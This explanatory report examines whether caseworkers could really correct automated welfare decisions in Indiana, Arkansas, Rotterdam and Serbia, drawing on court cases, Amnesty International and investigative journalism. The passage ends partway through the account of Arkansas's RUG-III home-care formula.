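# Nominal caseworker review in automated welfare systems in Indiana, Arkansas, Rotterdam and Serbia

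## What caseworker review is and when it becomes nominal

A caseworker is a frontline official who handles a person's claim for a public benefit. The term covers eligibility staff, assessing nurses, social workers and benefit investigators. Some of their work is clerical, such as collecting papers and applying thresholds, and some calls for judgement about a household's circumstances. Since the 2000s governments have given some of both kinds of work to software, usually while keeping an official formally responsible for the outcome. That official is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. This report examines how much officials could do about those mistakes in practice in Indiana, Arkansas, Rotterdam and Serbia.

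Indiana hired a group of companies led by IBM to modernise its welfare eligibility system. The ten-year contract was worth $1.3 billion, according to *State v. International Business Machines Corp* (2016), the Indiana Office of Court Services' summary of the later lawsuit. The governor cancelled the contract in late 2009, less than three years in, after complaints about long waits, lost documents and improper rejections, according to the Indianapolis public broadcaster WFYI (2018). In January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using a formula to set hours of home care for frail elderly and physically disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. A state court barred the formula in May 2018 because the department had not given proper public notice of it.

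Rotterdam gave each welfare recipient a risk score, a number between 0 and 1 meant to estimate how likely they were to be breaking benefit rules, and called in those with the highest scores. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, dates the system from January 2017 to February 2022. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model and its code, puts the suspension in mid-2021; the city probably stopped using the model then and gave up on repairing it some months later. Serbia's Social Card registry is the newest system. According to Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* (2023), it pulls records on applicants and recipients from tax, police, pension, employment and housing databases, and alerts a social worker when the records conflict with the eligibility rules.

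| Place | Years in use | Benefit | Automated part | Formally responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 2007 to late 2009 | Food stamps, Medicaid, cash aid for families | Intake by call centre, web form and scanned document; case tracking | State eligibility staff |
| Arkansas | January 2016 to May 2018 | Home care paid for by Medicaid | Calculation of each person's hours of care | Department of Human Services, whose nurses did the assessments |
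| Rotterdam | 2017 to 2021 or early 2022 | Municipal welfare benefit | Ranking of recipients for investigation | The city's income consultants |
| Serbia | Since March 2022 | Cash social assistance | Collection of records; alerts about conflicts | Social workers in local centres |

Only Rotterdam's system used machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from past examples. The examples were people the city had already investigated, each labelled as having broken the benefit rules or not. The resulting model combined 500 small decision trees built from 315 pieces of information about each person. The other three systems followed instructions that people had written. Arkansas's formula sorted people into categories by their answers to a questionnaire, Serbia's registry compares records with legal thresholds, and Indiana's software moved documents and tasks between workers.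 Two other cases are better known than any of these four. Australia's Robodebt scheme claimed debts from benefit recipients based on averaged annual income, and in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

### From application to appeal

A benefit claim usually begins with an application describing the claimant's household. The agency then gathers evidence from payslips, bank records, proof of address, an interview and sometimes a home visit. An official uses this evidence to make a determination, which is the decision to grant, refuse, reduce or end the benefit. The agency sends the claimant a notice of the result and the reasons for it. A claimant who disagrees can appeal, and someone other than the first official then reviews the case. Agencies also re-examine people who already receive benefits, and Rotterdam's ranking and many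 of Serbia's alerts belong to this later stage.

At the evidence stage, a caseworker has to judge whether a document is good enough, whether a missed appointment means that the claimant has lost interest or is in hospital, and whether to believe a record. A Serbian social worker gave Amnesty International the example of a person living alone in a three-room house. According to the registry's data, that was too much housing to qualify, but two of the rooms had no roof, which nobody would know without visiting.

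Some rules leave nothing to decide at the determination once the facts are settled. In Serbia in 2023, for example, a household was either above or below the income threshold of 11,445 dinars (97 euros) a month. The rules give no single answer to other questions, such as how many hours of help a person needs if they cannot get out of bed alone. Discretion is the authority to weigh a claimant's circumstances in such cases. Arkansas nurses had this discretion until 2016, within weekly maximums. *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2018) gives these as 48 hours in the programme for the elderly and 56 in the one for younger people.

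Discretion is easy to confuse with judgement about facts, but automation can remove either one without the other. According to Amnesty International, Serbian social workers before the registry tended to disregard old cars registered to very poor families, because they knew the families had sold the cars for scrap and never changed the papers. Disregarding the cars was a judgement about facts, and losing that kind of judgement produces factual errors. The social workers also overlooked small earnings from collecting bottles and metal. Amnesty International calls this a small discretion, but the income conditions had been in force since 2011, and a stricter official could call it a failure to apply the law. People's views on losing this discretion therefore depend on what they think of the rules.

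A claim can also go wrong because of the denial notice. In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012; summarised by the Indiana Office of Court Services), Indiana's Supreme Court held that the automated system's denial notices explained too little. It also held that the state could refuse food stamps to an applicant who failed to cooperate in establishing eligibility. If the agency has lost a document and the notice gives only a general reason, the claimant cannot tell which paper to send again, and may then be refused for failing to cooperate.

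### Four jobs behind one phrase

"Human in the loop" is the common phrase for any automated decision in which a person takes part. In benefit systems, it covers at least four jobs with very different amounts of power.

One role a caseworker can have is supplying the inputs. Arkansas nurses kept this role after 2016. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* explains that they still asked more than 280 assessment questions but could no longer determine the hours of care. Rotterdam's caseworkers also supplied inputs, because the fraud model's data included their written impressions of recipients, including comments on physical appearance. A person in this role influences the result but may not know how, and she never gets to judge whether it is right.

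Another is choosing whom to examine. This doesn't settle anyone's entitlement, but it decides who has to produce bank statements and answer questions. In Rotterdam, officials agreed the number of re-examinations with the council every year, and the risk model was one of several ways of choosing whom to re-examine, according to a Rotterdam City Council document. Lighthouse Reports found that, on average, about 1,000 people a year came under investigation because of their risk scores.

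The third job, approving a result, is what most people understand by human review of a decision. Indiana's state staff had this job, and so do Serbia's social workers, who must investigate an alert before anyone loses assistance. Rotterdam's income consultants had a version of it, deciding after an interview whether a person's benefit was lawful. The city cited this in defending the model. Its register entry said that the model's output did not indicate whether a benefit was lawful, and that employees carried out the same investigation however a recipient had been selected. That may well be right, but it concerns how the city decided each case and does little to explain why it selected one recipient for investigation rather than another.

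The last form of review is hearing an appeal. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks points out that the state of Indiana had to hold and pay for these hearings even though private employees had handled the applications. An appeal can bring in someone with full power to reverse a decision, but only if claimants understand that they may appeal and manage to do so. By then, their payments have often stopped. One woman in Amnesty International's study lost her assistance in February 2023 and learned in November that her second appeal had succeeded.

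An agency can therefore truthfully say that a human was involved even when no human did the one job that mattered to a particular claimant. In Arkansas, the clearest case, a nurse sat with the claimant and asked the questions, but a formula set the hours of care.

### Nominal review and rubber-stamping

Review is nominal when a person is formally responsible for a decision but has no real chance of changing it. In rubber-stamping, by contrast, the reviewer could change the output but approves it without examining it.

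The house with the missing roof illustrates both. Suppose a social worker visits and sees the two open rooms, but neither the software nor her instructions let her act on what she saw. Her review is nominal, however careful she was. If the system would accept a correction but a second social worker confirms the alert without leaving her desk, she has rubber-stamped it. The claimant loses the same money either way, but the remedies have little in common. Training, smaller caseloads or closer supervision might get the second social worker to visit, but they would not enable the first to act on what she saw.

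Counting how often caseworkers override the system's output does not show whether their review is nominal. If reviewers approve 99 outputs in 100, they may be powerless or careless, or the outputs may be right 99 times in 100. To tell these apart, an investigator has to know what would have happened if a reviewer had objected. That requires examining the instructions staff received, what the software allowed them to enter, and what happened to anyone who tried to object.

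Automation bias, which is often cited in discussions of nominal review, is a tendency to follow a system's output despite contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It is one possible cause of rubber-stamping, alongside overwork and indifference, but writers on welfare automation sometimes apply the term too broadly. Amnesty International reports that Serbian social workers frequently deferred to the registry's data even when they had established that the data were wrong, and attributes this partly to automation bias and partly to their inability to change the data. The second explanation does not involve bias, because a social worker who follows a record she knows is false, only because she cannot correct it, has still judged the case correctly.

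### Five conditions of real review

"No real chance" needs spelling out before anyone can apply it to an actual office. Five conditions serve as a working test:

1. The reviewer can see the evidence behind the output, and can look at evidence that the system left out.
2. The reviewer understands what the output means and roughly how the system arrived at it.
3. The reviewer has both the authority and the technical means to change the result.
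4. The reviewer has time to examine the case.
5. Changing the result brings the reviewer no penalty.

These have no legal standing, and courts and regulators apply their own tests of whether human involvement is genuine. The first three follow Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some forbid decisions made entirely by a machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" oversight. Green interprets the last group as calling for overseers who can override the algorithm, understand how it works, and take account of other relevant information.

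Time and freedom from penalty are additions to Green's list, though he has raised time elsewhere. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports him telling the *Financial Times* that human overseers have many cases to review and a tight schedule. He was discussing algorithms in general, with Gmail's spam filter as an example, but the point also applies to welfare offices. The concern about penalties comes from Serbia, where some social workers told Amnesty International that they hesitated to contradict an alert for fear of sanctions, because the ministry could now watch everything that happened in their centres. The ministry maintains that social workers have full autonomy.

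Some missing conditions weaken review more than others. Without authority, review is nominal, however much time or training the caseworker has. When people in Arkansas raised the possibility of going back to nurses' judgement, a federal Medicaid official replied in an email, quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, that "the State may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours."

Missing evidence can also make a review nominal, though less visibly. Eubanks describes how documents in Indiana were lost or damaged when they were faxed and scanned. An official who found a paper missing from such a file might have had full power to approve the claim but no way of knowing that the claimant had sent the paper. Of the conditions for meaningful review, agencies seem most willing to do without understanding. Serbia's labour ministry told Amnesty International that social workers did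 not need to know how the registry worked to do their job. That is almost defensible for a simple alert about a bank balance, but much less so when the balance belongs to somebody else and the social worker has to explain to the claimant where the figure came from and how to get it corrected.

Nominal review is harder to distinguish from rubber-stamping when the constraints are time and penalties, because these vary in degree. An official with three minutes per file could in principle investigate any one file, but not all of them. Calling this rubber-stamping blames the official for a pace the agency set. "Nominal" is the fairer word when the pressure is so strong that hardly anyone in the job could resist it.

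Green would expect little even from an agency that met every condition. The first flaw he finds in the 41 policies is that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He bases this on evidence from experiments and practice, and warns that even "meaningful" oversight may not improve decisions. The second flaw follows from the first, because promising a human check makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid blame for the harm. Under his proposal, before adopting a system, an agency would have to show that an algorithm belongs in the decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that case.

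His argument limits what the five conditions can establish. A bad failure of any one is good reason to doubt that review protected claimants. But even if all five hold, they show only that a caseworker had a fair chance to correct the output, not that she used it well. There is also a reasonable case for giving caseworkers less opportunity to make corrections. The official who ruled out nurse discretion in Arkansas objected to it as "subjective", and Eubanks, a critic of automated eligibility, acknowledges that benefit recipients have long accused caseworkers of racial and class bias.

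## Indiana's contractor-prepared cases and state approval

Until 2007, every welfare recipient in Indiana dealt in person with a single caseworker, who was a state employee. Governor Mitch Daniels called the system America's worst, and his officials planned to replace it with remote eligibility, a model Texas had already tried. People would apply online or by telephone, and staff would decide their cases centrally rather than in county offices. The state signed its agreement with IBM on 27 December 2006. *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (Justice David, 2016), the Indiana Supreme Court's opinion in the dispute that followed, lists the aims as call centres, remote access, a paperless document system, less fraud and lower administrative costs.

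In the counties that switched, caseworkers were no longer assigned their own households. Instead, a computerised queue gave each task to whichever worker was free. Eubanks writes in *Want to Cut Welfare?* (The Nation) that no single worker ever saw an applicant's whole situation. Fred Gilbert, who spent more than 30 years as a caseworker in Fort Wayne, told her, "We became slaves to the task system." The change probably affected accuracy as well as working conditions. Previously, the worker who noticed a missing payslip was likely to be the one who had asked for it, but under the queue, whoever noticed it might never have spoken to the applicant.

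The new system started in 12 counties around Marion in late 2007 and eventually reached 59 of the state's 92 counties. Wu and Meyer (2023) report in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* that those 59 counties held 48 percent of the caseload. The other 33 kept the existing procedures, although IBM's group helped process applications there too.

### Who moved and who could still decide

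In March 2007, more than 1,500 of Indiana's roughly 2,200 state eligibility workers moved to Affiliated Computer Services (ACS), a Dallas company with the largest share of the work under IBM, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Outsourcing plan for Indiana's welfare system begins with state workers' switch*. About 700 stayed with the state. Indiana had 1.1 million people on benefits at the time, so the number of recipients per state employee rose from about 500 to nearly 1,600. That overstates the change in workload, because ACS staff now prepared the cases, but it gives an idea of how few public officials remained to check them.

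Indiana could not hand all of its welfare work to contractors. Federal law allowed only "state merit staff", civil servants hired and promoted under public-service rules, to authorise food stamps. Medicaid had a comparable restriction. Each state had to name a single agency to run the programme, and in those years the agency could delegate discretion in running it only to its own officials. Indiana's agency was the Family and Social Services Administration.

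Zach Main, who ran the agency's Division of Family Resources, said the outsourced work involved only collecting the documents needed to verify a client's eligibility. But the Indiana Daily Student also reported that the contractors would recommend to state workers which benefits each client should receive. The state worker's job would then be to accept or reject an answer the contractor had already reached.

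Days before the transfer, a regional administrator of the Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency that oversees food stamps, wrote to Indiana about whether it would have enough people to do that job. He asked for a more detailed contingency plan so that the state could respond quickly if "the number of state merit staff is not sufficient". The state told him that it had such a plan. Texas had cancelled a similar contract that month, and the loss of experienced state caseworkers had been one of the main problems there.

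### One application, step by step

Applicants in the 59 counties began their applications online, by telephone, or at a library, clinic or nursing home that had agreed to help. At Muncie's public library, staff and volunteers read the questions aloud to people who could not use the computer, including questions about their mental and physical health.

ACS employees screened the application, and the computer system scheduled an interview, often by telephone. Accounts differ on who conducted the interview. The Indiana Supreme Court's opinion in *Perdue v. Gargano* refers to an agency caseworker, while Eubanks refers to private call-centre employees. Applicants may not have known whether they were speaking to state or private staff. A later class action, reported in Courthouse News' *Class Sues IBM Over Medicaid Disaster*, alleged that the contractors presented themselves to applicants as the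 state agency.

After the interview the applicant received State Form 2032, a checklist of the kinds of proof required, such as identity or bank accounts. The interviewer ticked the relevant boxes and sometimes wrote the name of a specific document in the margin. According to the ACLU, the civil liberties group whose Indiana branch brought the *Perdue* case, the agency asked for as many as 20 to 30 documents. The applicant faxed copies to a processing centre in Marion, where contractor staff had to turn each page into an image and attach it to the right case. They also entered the facts into the computer system, then passed the case to a state employee with a recommendation.

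The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Official admits welfare privatization lacks personal touch* reported that Anne Murphy, who headed the agency from early 2009, told lawmakers that the system gave both state caseworkers and their private partners access to every recipient's file. A state employee who doubted a recommendation could therefore open the scanned documents herself. But she could not see lost pages, and she would find a page attached to another family's case only if she thought to look for it. She also may not have spoken to the applicant.

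A state employee approved a case by authorising the result, and the agency then sent out a notice. The court opinions and press reports do not describe the screen the employee used, or whether she had to give a reason for agreeing. In a more recent State of Indiana job notice, a "State Eligibility Consultant" reviews applications and tasks, makes corrections and authorises benefits. If the post was similar in 2008, state employees had the technical means to change what the contractor had prepared.

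### How a missing page became "failure to cooperate"

Indiana's denial notices gave reasons by code. Code 315 meant failure to cooperate in verifying income, code 484 meant failure to cooperate in verifying the value of resources, and code 309 meant failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility, which could cover almost anything. All three describe the applicant's conduct, but the agency often knew only that a page or a completed call was missing from the file when the deadline passed.

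A page could be missing because the applicant never sent it, because the fax was too dark to read, because it was lost in Marion, or because a clerk indexed it to the wrong case. Advocates called the processing centre "the black hole in Marion". In March 2009 Murphy sent IBM a list of 36 problems, including wrongly categorised document images, incomplete data gathering and clients who did not receive their post. Any of these three problems could make a cooperative applicant look uncooperative. Telephone interviews could also make cooperative applicants look uncooperative. The agency gave applicants a two-hour slot, but Eubanks reports that calls came hours or even days late, and that applicants who were no longer waiting by the phone lost their claims.

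The food stamp regulations were meant to prevent this. An agency must deny an application at once if the household refuses to cooperate. If the household merely fails to cooperate, the agency must offer help, and it can deny the application on the 30th day only if the delay is the household's fault. The delay counts as the household's fault only if the agency has already taken every step it owed the household. An official who approved a denial for failure to cooperate therefore had to establish both that the applicant had not done her part and that the agency had done its own, and a scanned file is poor evidence of either.

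The Los Angeles Times' *Indiana's bumpy road to privatization* documents one such case. An 80-year-old woman in Terre Haute lived on $600 a month and a $97 monthly Medicaid payment. In 2008 she missed a required call to an eligibility hotline because she was in hospital with congestive heart failure. The $97 stopped without warning, and the state explained why only later. Relatives who were short of money themselves supported her for months, until lawyers from Legal Services pressed the state into restoring the benefit.

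It is unknown whether any state employee examined this file before the payment stopped. An employee who did would have seen that a call was due and found no record that it took place. The file would not have mentioned a hospital unless somebody had phoned the woman's home and written down what a relative said. On that evidence the closure would have looked correct, and the employee would have had no reason to use her power to reject it. A caseworker who knew the woman might have wondered why an 80-year-old with a weak heart had not been in touch, and phoned to find out.

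Sheila Perdue had received food stamps and Medicaid for three or four years when the agency told her in December 2007 that she had to be recertified. She has seventy percent nerve damage in both ears and could not hear the interviewer properly over the telephone. She asked for an interview in person, but the interviewer said she could not have one. She then took her papers to one of the agency's help centres and asked for help with the forms. Nobody helped her, so she filled them in as well as she could. Months later, according to the ACLU of Indiana, she received a notice ending her benefits for "failure to cooperate".

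Possibly nobody handling the hospital case knew why the call never came. Perdue, however, had explained her difficulty to an interviewer and asked for help at an office. Either the official who authorised the termination never received this information, or she received it and it made no difference. The first would be nominal review and the second close to rubber-stamping, and the undisputed facts in *Perdue* do not show which happened.

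### Whether the targets rewarded closing cases

IBM's contract tied money to several kinds of performance. The standards for accurate processing, called service levels, were to apply only once the new system was running in every county, which never happened. The key performance indicators included timeliness, and the state and IBM agreed to apply some of these indicators early. While the system was spreading through the 59 counties, IBM could therefore lose money for slow work, but the contract's penalties for inaccurate processing were not yet in force. IBM could still face federal fines.

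Speed and accuracy conflict here because a denial also counts as a decision. Federal law requires a state to approve or deny most food stamp applications within 30 days, and emergency ones within seven. If a document is still missing on the 30th day through the household's fault, the agency may deny the application or leave it pending. Leaving it pending helps an applicant who is still trying to get a letter from a former employer, but the case stays open. If Indiana's indicators counted decisions as the federal rule does, staff had a reason to prefer denial.

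In its lawsuit against IBM, the state alleged that workers began routinely denying applications just to reduce the backlog, the Los Angeles Times reported. Eubanks gives the same account and blames the performance measures. The state was suing for money, so it had an incentive to make the project look bad. But the allegation was also awkward for the state, because its own employees were supposed to have the final say on those denials.

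The fines were probably too small to explain much. By the time Murphy testified in 2009, IBM had paid about $260,000 in sanctions, on a contract that eventually brought it more than $437 million in fees. Closing cases didn't produce good timeliness figures either. The trial court found that certain timeliness measures were "consistently missing the mark", and the Indianapolis Business Journal reported that the state decided only 64 percent of food stamp cases on time in September 2009, and fewer than half of the emergency ones. The most likely explanation is that a growing backlog put pressure on staff and supervisors to clear cases, and closing a case over a missing document was the quickest way to do it. That would have happened under most contracts with too few workers, though this one did little to discourage it.

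### What state staff did with the prepared files

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from Eubanks, who writes in The Nation that by 2009 more than a million people had lost or been denied benefits, and that denials were 54 percent higher than in the previous three years. Elsewhere she puts the number denied at more than 700,000 over the project's first three years. The larger figure may include people who lost benefits they already had, but she doesn't reconcile the two figures.

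The 54 percent rise in denials is limited evidence of bad decisions. Eubanks herself reports that the recession, the floods and wider eligibility for food stamps more than doubled applications for help, so denials could have risen by that much even if officials turned away a smaller share of applicants. Wu and Meyer offer firmer evidence of harm, since they compare counties with and without the system and find that enrolment fell in all three programmes.

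The most useful measure of the quality of individual decisions is the federal "negative error rate", which is how often a state wrongly denies or closes food stamp cases. The Los Angeles Times reports that Indiana's rate rose to just over 13 percent in the 2008 fiscal year, more than double the year before and the largest increase in the country. About one in eight denials and closures was therefore wrong despite state approval. The rate covers the whole state, including counties that still used the old procedures, so it may have been higher in counties using the new system.

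Even so, an error rate, like an override rate, cannot show why the check failed. The available evidence is indirect, because neither *Perdue* nor the Supreme Court's opinions in the IBM case contain findings on the main questions: how long state staff spent on each case, how often they rejected a recommendation, and what happened when they did.

The class action complaint comes closest to addressing the point, alleging that the agency had the final say on Medicaid applications but relied on the contractors' recommendations. This is only an allegation, and "relied" could mean anything from careful reading to automatic approval. The complaint also alleges that the contractors' staff were poorly trained and not allowed to investigate problems. Eubanks similarly writes in The Nation that after modernisation eligibility workers could no longer take independent action to help clients get verified.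 She does not distinguish state from contractor staff, but if her claim covers state staff, an official who suspected that a page was missing could not simply phone the landlord or employer.

Federal reviewers looked mainly at results. In June 2008, food stamp officials asked the state for a plan to deal with late decisions. In 2009, the federal agency that runs Medicaid wrote to Murphy about complaints of unanswered applications, people wrongly removed from the programme, and denials without proper notice of the right to appeal. It told her that Indiana was not complying with federal rules. As the court opinion and the press describe these interventions, federal officials did not examine how state employees reviewed the files that contractors sent them. Murphy blamed intake, telling lawmakers that many of the errors came from too little face-to-face contact with clients.

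Senior officials were slow to acknowledge the failures in public. In May 2008 Murphy's predecessor, Mitch Roob, told the legislature that the state was serving more people, and faster, than ever. That October the director of the Division of Family Resources gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten in a satisfaction survey. In December Daniels called the new system "far better than what preceded it". Roob, at least, knew of some problems, because he had met IBM in November to discuss them. Either the state employees who approved cases were not noticing the wrongful closures, or their concerns were not changing what their superiors said.

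"Nominal review" seems a better description than "rubber-stamping" for closures that rested on a lost document or an unexplained missed call, because the file did not contain the evidence against closing the case. Rubber-stamping may well have been common too, given how few state caseworkers there were, but nobody has shown that it was.

### *Perdue v. Gargano* and the denial notices

The claimant was best placed to correct a false "failure to cooperate", but the notices did not name the missing document. The ACLU of Indiana brought a class action over this in 2008. The trial court ruled for the state on the notices, the Court of Appeals reversed, and in 2012 the Indiana Supreme Court unanimously held that the notices violated constitutional due process. Justice Dickson, who wrote the opinion in *Perdue v. Gargano*, relied on *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the US Supreme Court's 1970 decision on the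 right to a hearing before welfare benefits end. He reasoned that nobody can prepare a defence at a hearing without knowing the facts behind the decision. A code such as "failure to cooperate in verifying income" gives a conclusion, but the applicant also needs to know what she was required to do and how she fell short.

The state's main reply was that applicants already had Form 2032, which listed exactly what to send, and that the form and the notice together were very specific. The court rejected this because the form came before the decision. At best, an applicant could use it to guess which of the listed items had caused the trouble, and an applicant who had sent everything could not even do that. The notice also gave a free telephone number, though callers in Indiana often faced a long wait on hold. The court found the number insufficient because the state could not make people call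 to learn the reasons it owed them.

In weighing the cost of better notices, the court wrote that the state "necessarily already knows why it is denying benefits" and so needed only to pass the explanation on. That is less obviously true when an official had authorised a contractor's recommendation with a code attached than when a caseworker had decided the case herself. If the official could not name the missing document, someone had to identify it before the state could send a specific notice, and doing so would often have exposed the error. The court's rule may therefore have been more useful as a check on the agency than as information for claimants.

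The Indiana Supreme Court ruled that the state could deny food stamps for failure to cooperate. The trial court had barred such denials on the ground that federal law mentions only refusal to cooperate. The plaintiffs had not argued that Indiana skipped the steps the regulations require before such a denial, so the Supreme Court did not consider whether the state had. It also held that disability law entitled Perdue to reasonable accommodation, but not necessarily to a caseworker.

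The ACLU of Indiana credits the ruling with changing how the agency takes in applications. On the day of the decision, however, one of the ACLU's lawyers said the notice problem persisted even though the state had since modified the system, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal.

### *State v. IBM*

Daniels cancelled the contract in October 2009, and on 13 May 2010 the state and IBM sued each other. Indiana sought more than $170 million and IBM more than $52 million. The litigation lasted more than nine years.

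| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | Marion Superior Court | State fails to prove a material breach; IBM to receive $52 million in all |
| 2014 | Court of Appeals | IBM materially breached the contract |
| March 2016 | Indiana Supreme Court | Same conclusion on different grounds; case returns to the trial court for damages |
| August 2017 | Marion Superior Court | $128 million in damages to the state, less about $49.5 million owed to IBM |
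| 2018 | Court of Appeals | Damages stand; IBM to receive interest dating from 2012 |
| June 2019 | Indiana Supreme Court | Damages stand; interest to run from the later judgment |
| October 2019 | Indiana Supreme Court | Interest to run from 14 March 2018 |

The first judge, David Dreyer, thought neither side deserved to win. The Indiana Lawyer's *State must pay $52M over terminated welfare contract* reports that he called the affair a "perfect storm" of misguided policy and corporate ambition. The Supreme Court was harder on IBM. Justice David found no single decisive breach but held that the repeated failures together amounted to one. He cited the missed timeliness targets, Murphy's 36 problems, the federal complaints and admissions by IBM's executives, one of whom testified that the project had not performed at a satisfactory level. After the offset, IBM owed $78.2 million, a figure Justice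 David (2019) left in place in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana*. That October, the Indiana Supreme Court (2019) addressed the last question, the date from which IBM's interest ran.

IBM argued that events had overwhelmed a workable system. Unemployment in Indiana more than doubled in the recession. When floods hit the state in 2008, the parties suspended the rollout to make way for disaster relief. A new state health insurance plan drew far more applications than officials had predicted, and the state expanded IBM's duties eleven times. The trial court accepted that the recession and the floods had contributed to the early difficulties.

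The Supreme Court refused to consider any of this as an excuse, for contractual reasons. The agreement was based on the assumption that there would be no serious downturn, and it set out how IBM could request changes if there was one. IBM never requested any, and it never gave formal notice that the floods had prevented it from performing. It had also already received extra payment for the insurance applications. These are good reasons to hold IBM to the contract, but they do not settle how much the surge contributed to people losing their benefits.

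The recession probably explains a good part of the delays. An IBM spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that there had never been enough caseworkers, which fits a concern federal officials had raised in 2007. The recession explains the wrongful closures less well, because problems appeared immediately in the 12-county pilot, before the recession had hit the state hard, and the negative error rate fell to 4 percent in the 2010 fiscal year, when unemployment was still high. More applications meant more lost pages, but the decision to treat a lost page as the applicant's fault did not depend on the number of applications.

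IBM also argued that the state's own plan was at fault because it eliminated face-to-face meetings. The court answered that IBM would presumably not have signed the contract if it had thought the plan unworkable. That answer also settles who pays without settling whether IBM was right about the plan. Daniels seemed to agree with IBM when he described the project as a "flawed concept that simply did not work out in practice".

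### The hybrid system

The state decided on a replacement in September 2009, a month before it dismissed IBM. It called this "Plan B" and later the hybrid system. Sears (2009), in *IBM Fired from $1.34 Billion Contract with State of Indiana*, reported that officials explained the change by contrasting IBM's task-based approach with a case-based one. Applicants could again meet someone at a county office. Calls went directly to the counties, where local caseworkers managed the cases. The two large call centres became "change centers", which dealt with simple matters such as a new address. The web applications and scanned files stayed, and people could still apply by telephone or computer.

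Murphy did not want to go back to a single caseworker for each recipient, and the state called the new arrangement "localized team based case management". A claimant thus got a local team that could be expected to know her case, but not necessarily one official who did. The state also hired 98 employees in response to the old system's shortcomings and tried unsuccessfully to recover $36.5 million for their salaries from IBM, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *COA upholds $78 million for state in IBM suit, awards IBM interest*.

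IBM's liability for $125 million depended on how different the hybrid was. The Court of Appeals treated it as essentially the same service that IBM had failed to deliver, so IBM had to pay for the switch. The Supreme Court let this stand, but Justice Slaughter dissented. He pointed out that the hybrid needed more staff and office space, and that the state had first asked IBM to provide it as a change to the contract, but the two could not agree on a price. His account is the more persuasive description of caseworkers' daily work.

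Four days after Daniels cancelled the contract, a federal judge ordered the state to decide 80 percent of new food stamp cases on time within a year and 90 percent within 18 months. The Indiana Lawyer's *Ruling for IBM likely first act in legal epic* reports that by 2012 Daniels was claiming the backlog had fallen by 81 percent since IBM left. Advocates for recipients credited the improvement to the return of local caseworkers, while a lawyer for the state credited better management of the contractors. The state had changed the staffing, the management and the way of working at about the same time, so these figures cannot show which change mattered most, or whether state employees were now rejecting more of what contractors sent them.

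Private companies continued to prepare the cases. ACS, which advocates had blamed for many of the failures, received a new eight-year contract worth $638 million. More recently, another contractor, Knowledge Services, has recruited the eligibility specialists who take applicants through the process, now largely in person. State consultants review and authorise the benefits. Under Indiana's policy manual, staff must still deny an application if the applicant does not cooperate with the interview. For food stamps, they must do so on the 30th day.

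## Arkansas nurses and the formula that set home-care hours

In Indiana, a state employee could reject the contractor's recommendation but had often never spoken to the applicant. In Arkansas in 2016, a nurse visited the client at home and could see how he ate and whether he could turn over in bed, but she had no say in how many hours of care he would get.

The programme, ARChoices, pays for help at home for people over 65 and for younger adults with physical disabilities who might otherwise have to live in a nursing home. It is a Medicaid "waiver", which means the federal government relaxes some of its usual rules so that a state can serve a particular group. An aide helps people get up, wash, dress, eat and use the toilet. The state can also pay a relative to do this. Legal Aid of Arkansas, the non-profit law firm that later fought the formula, reports that the programme had room for about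 8,200 people in 2017. The department estimated that each person cost Medicaid an average of about $18,000 a year, compared with $50,000 for a person in an institution.

### How nurses set the hours

Until 2013, a nurse from the Arkansas Department of Human Services visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours to allow. The department then gave its nurses ArPath, a computerised assessment with more than 280 questions. The department says it used ArPath only to determine eligibility in those years. That fits Legal Aid's account, in which the nurse went through all the questions and then set the hours herself. Midpage (2017), a legal database, says in its summary of a later Arkansas Supreme Court decision that nurses had this discretion for about 17 years.

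Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and cannot use her hands. Under this arrangement she received 56 hours of care a week, the most the programme allowed. An aide came in the morning, at lunch and in the evening, and once Dobbs had been put to bed, she stayed where the aide had left her until the next morning. Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy and served as an alderman in the small town of Cash, received 56 hours too. His parents provided his care and the state paid for it, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020). His mother had given up a job with the county to look after him.

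Nurses reassessed people regularly. Dobbs did not worry about these visits, since she was not going to recover and saw no reason for her hours to change.

### From answers to hours

The formula that replaced the nurses' judgement is a case-mix system, which sorts people into groups with similar characteristics and costs of care and gives everyone in a group the same allowance. Brant Fries, a professor at the University of Michigan, began developing such systems for nursing homes in the 1980s. The groups are called resource utilization groups, or RUGs. In 2000, Bjorkgren, Fries and Shugarman adapted the nursing-home version in *A RUG-III Case-Mix System for Home Care*, using data on 804 people who had sought home care in Michigan.

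The software first looks for a clinical category. There are seven, and it checks them in a fixed order:

1. Special Rehabilitation, for people who receive at least two hours of therapy a week.
2. Extensive Services, for example a ventilator.
3. Special Care, for example tube feeding, multiple sclerosis or a deep pressure sore.
4. Clinically Complex, for example cerebral palsy or pneumonia.
5. Impaired Cognition.
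6. Behaviour Problems.
7. Reduced Physical Functions, which takes everybody else.

The categories are ordered from the highest predicted use of staff time to the lowest, according to the Canadian Institute for Health Information's *Resource Utilization Groups III Home Care (RUG-III-HC) Job Aid* (2017). Most categories also require a certain level of physical dependence.

Next, the software adds up points for four daily activities: moving in bed, transferring (from bed to chair, for instance), using the toilet and eating. In the Michigan study, the total ran from 4, for a person who needs little or no help, to 15. The software uses cut-offs in this total to divide most of the categories into smaller groups. It splits the least dependent people further by whether they can prepare meals, manage their medicines and use a telephone. The result is 23 groups.

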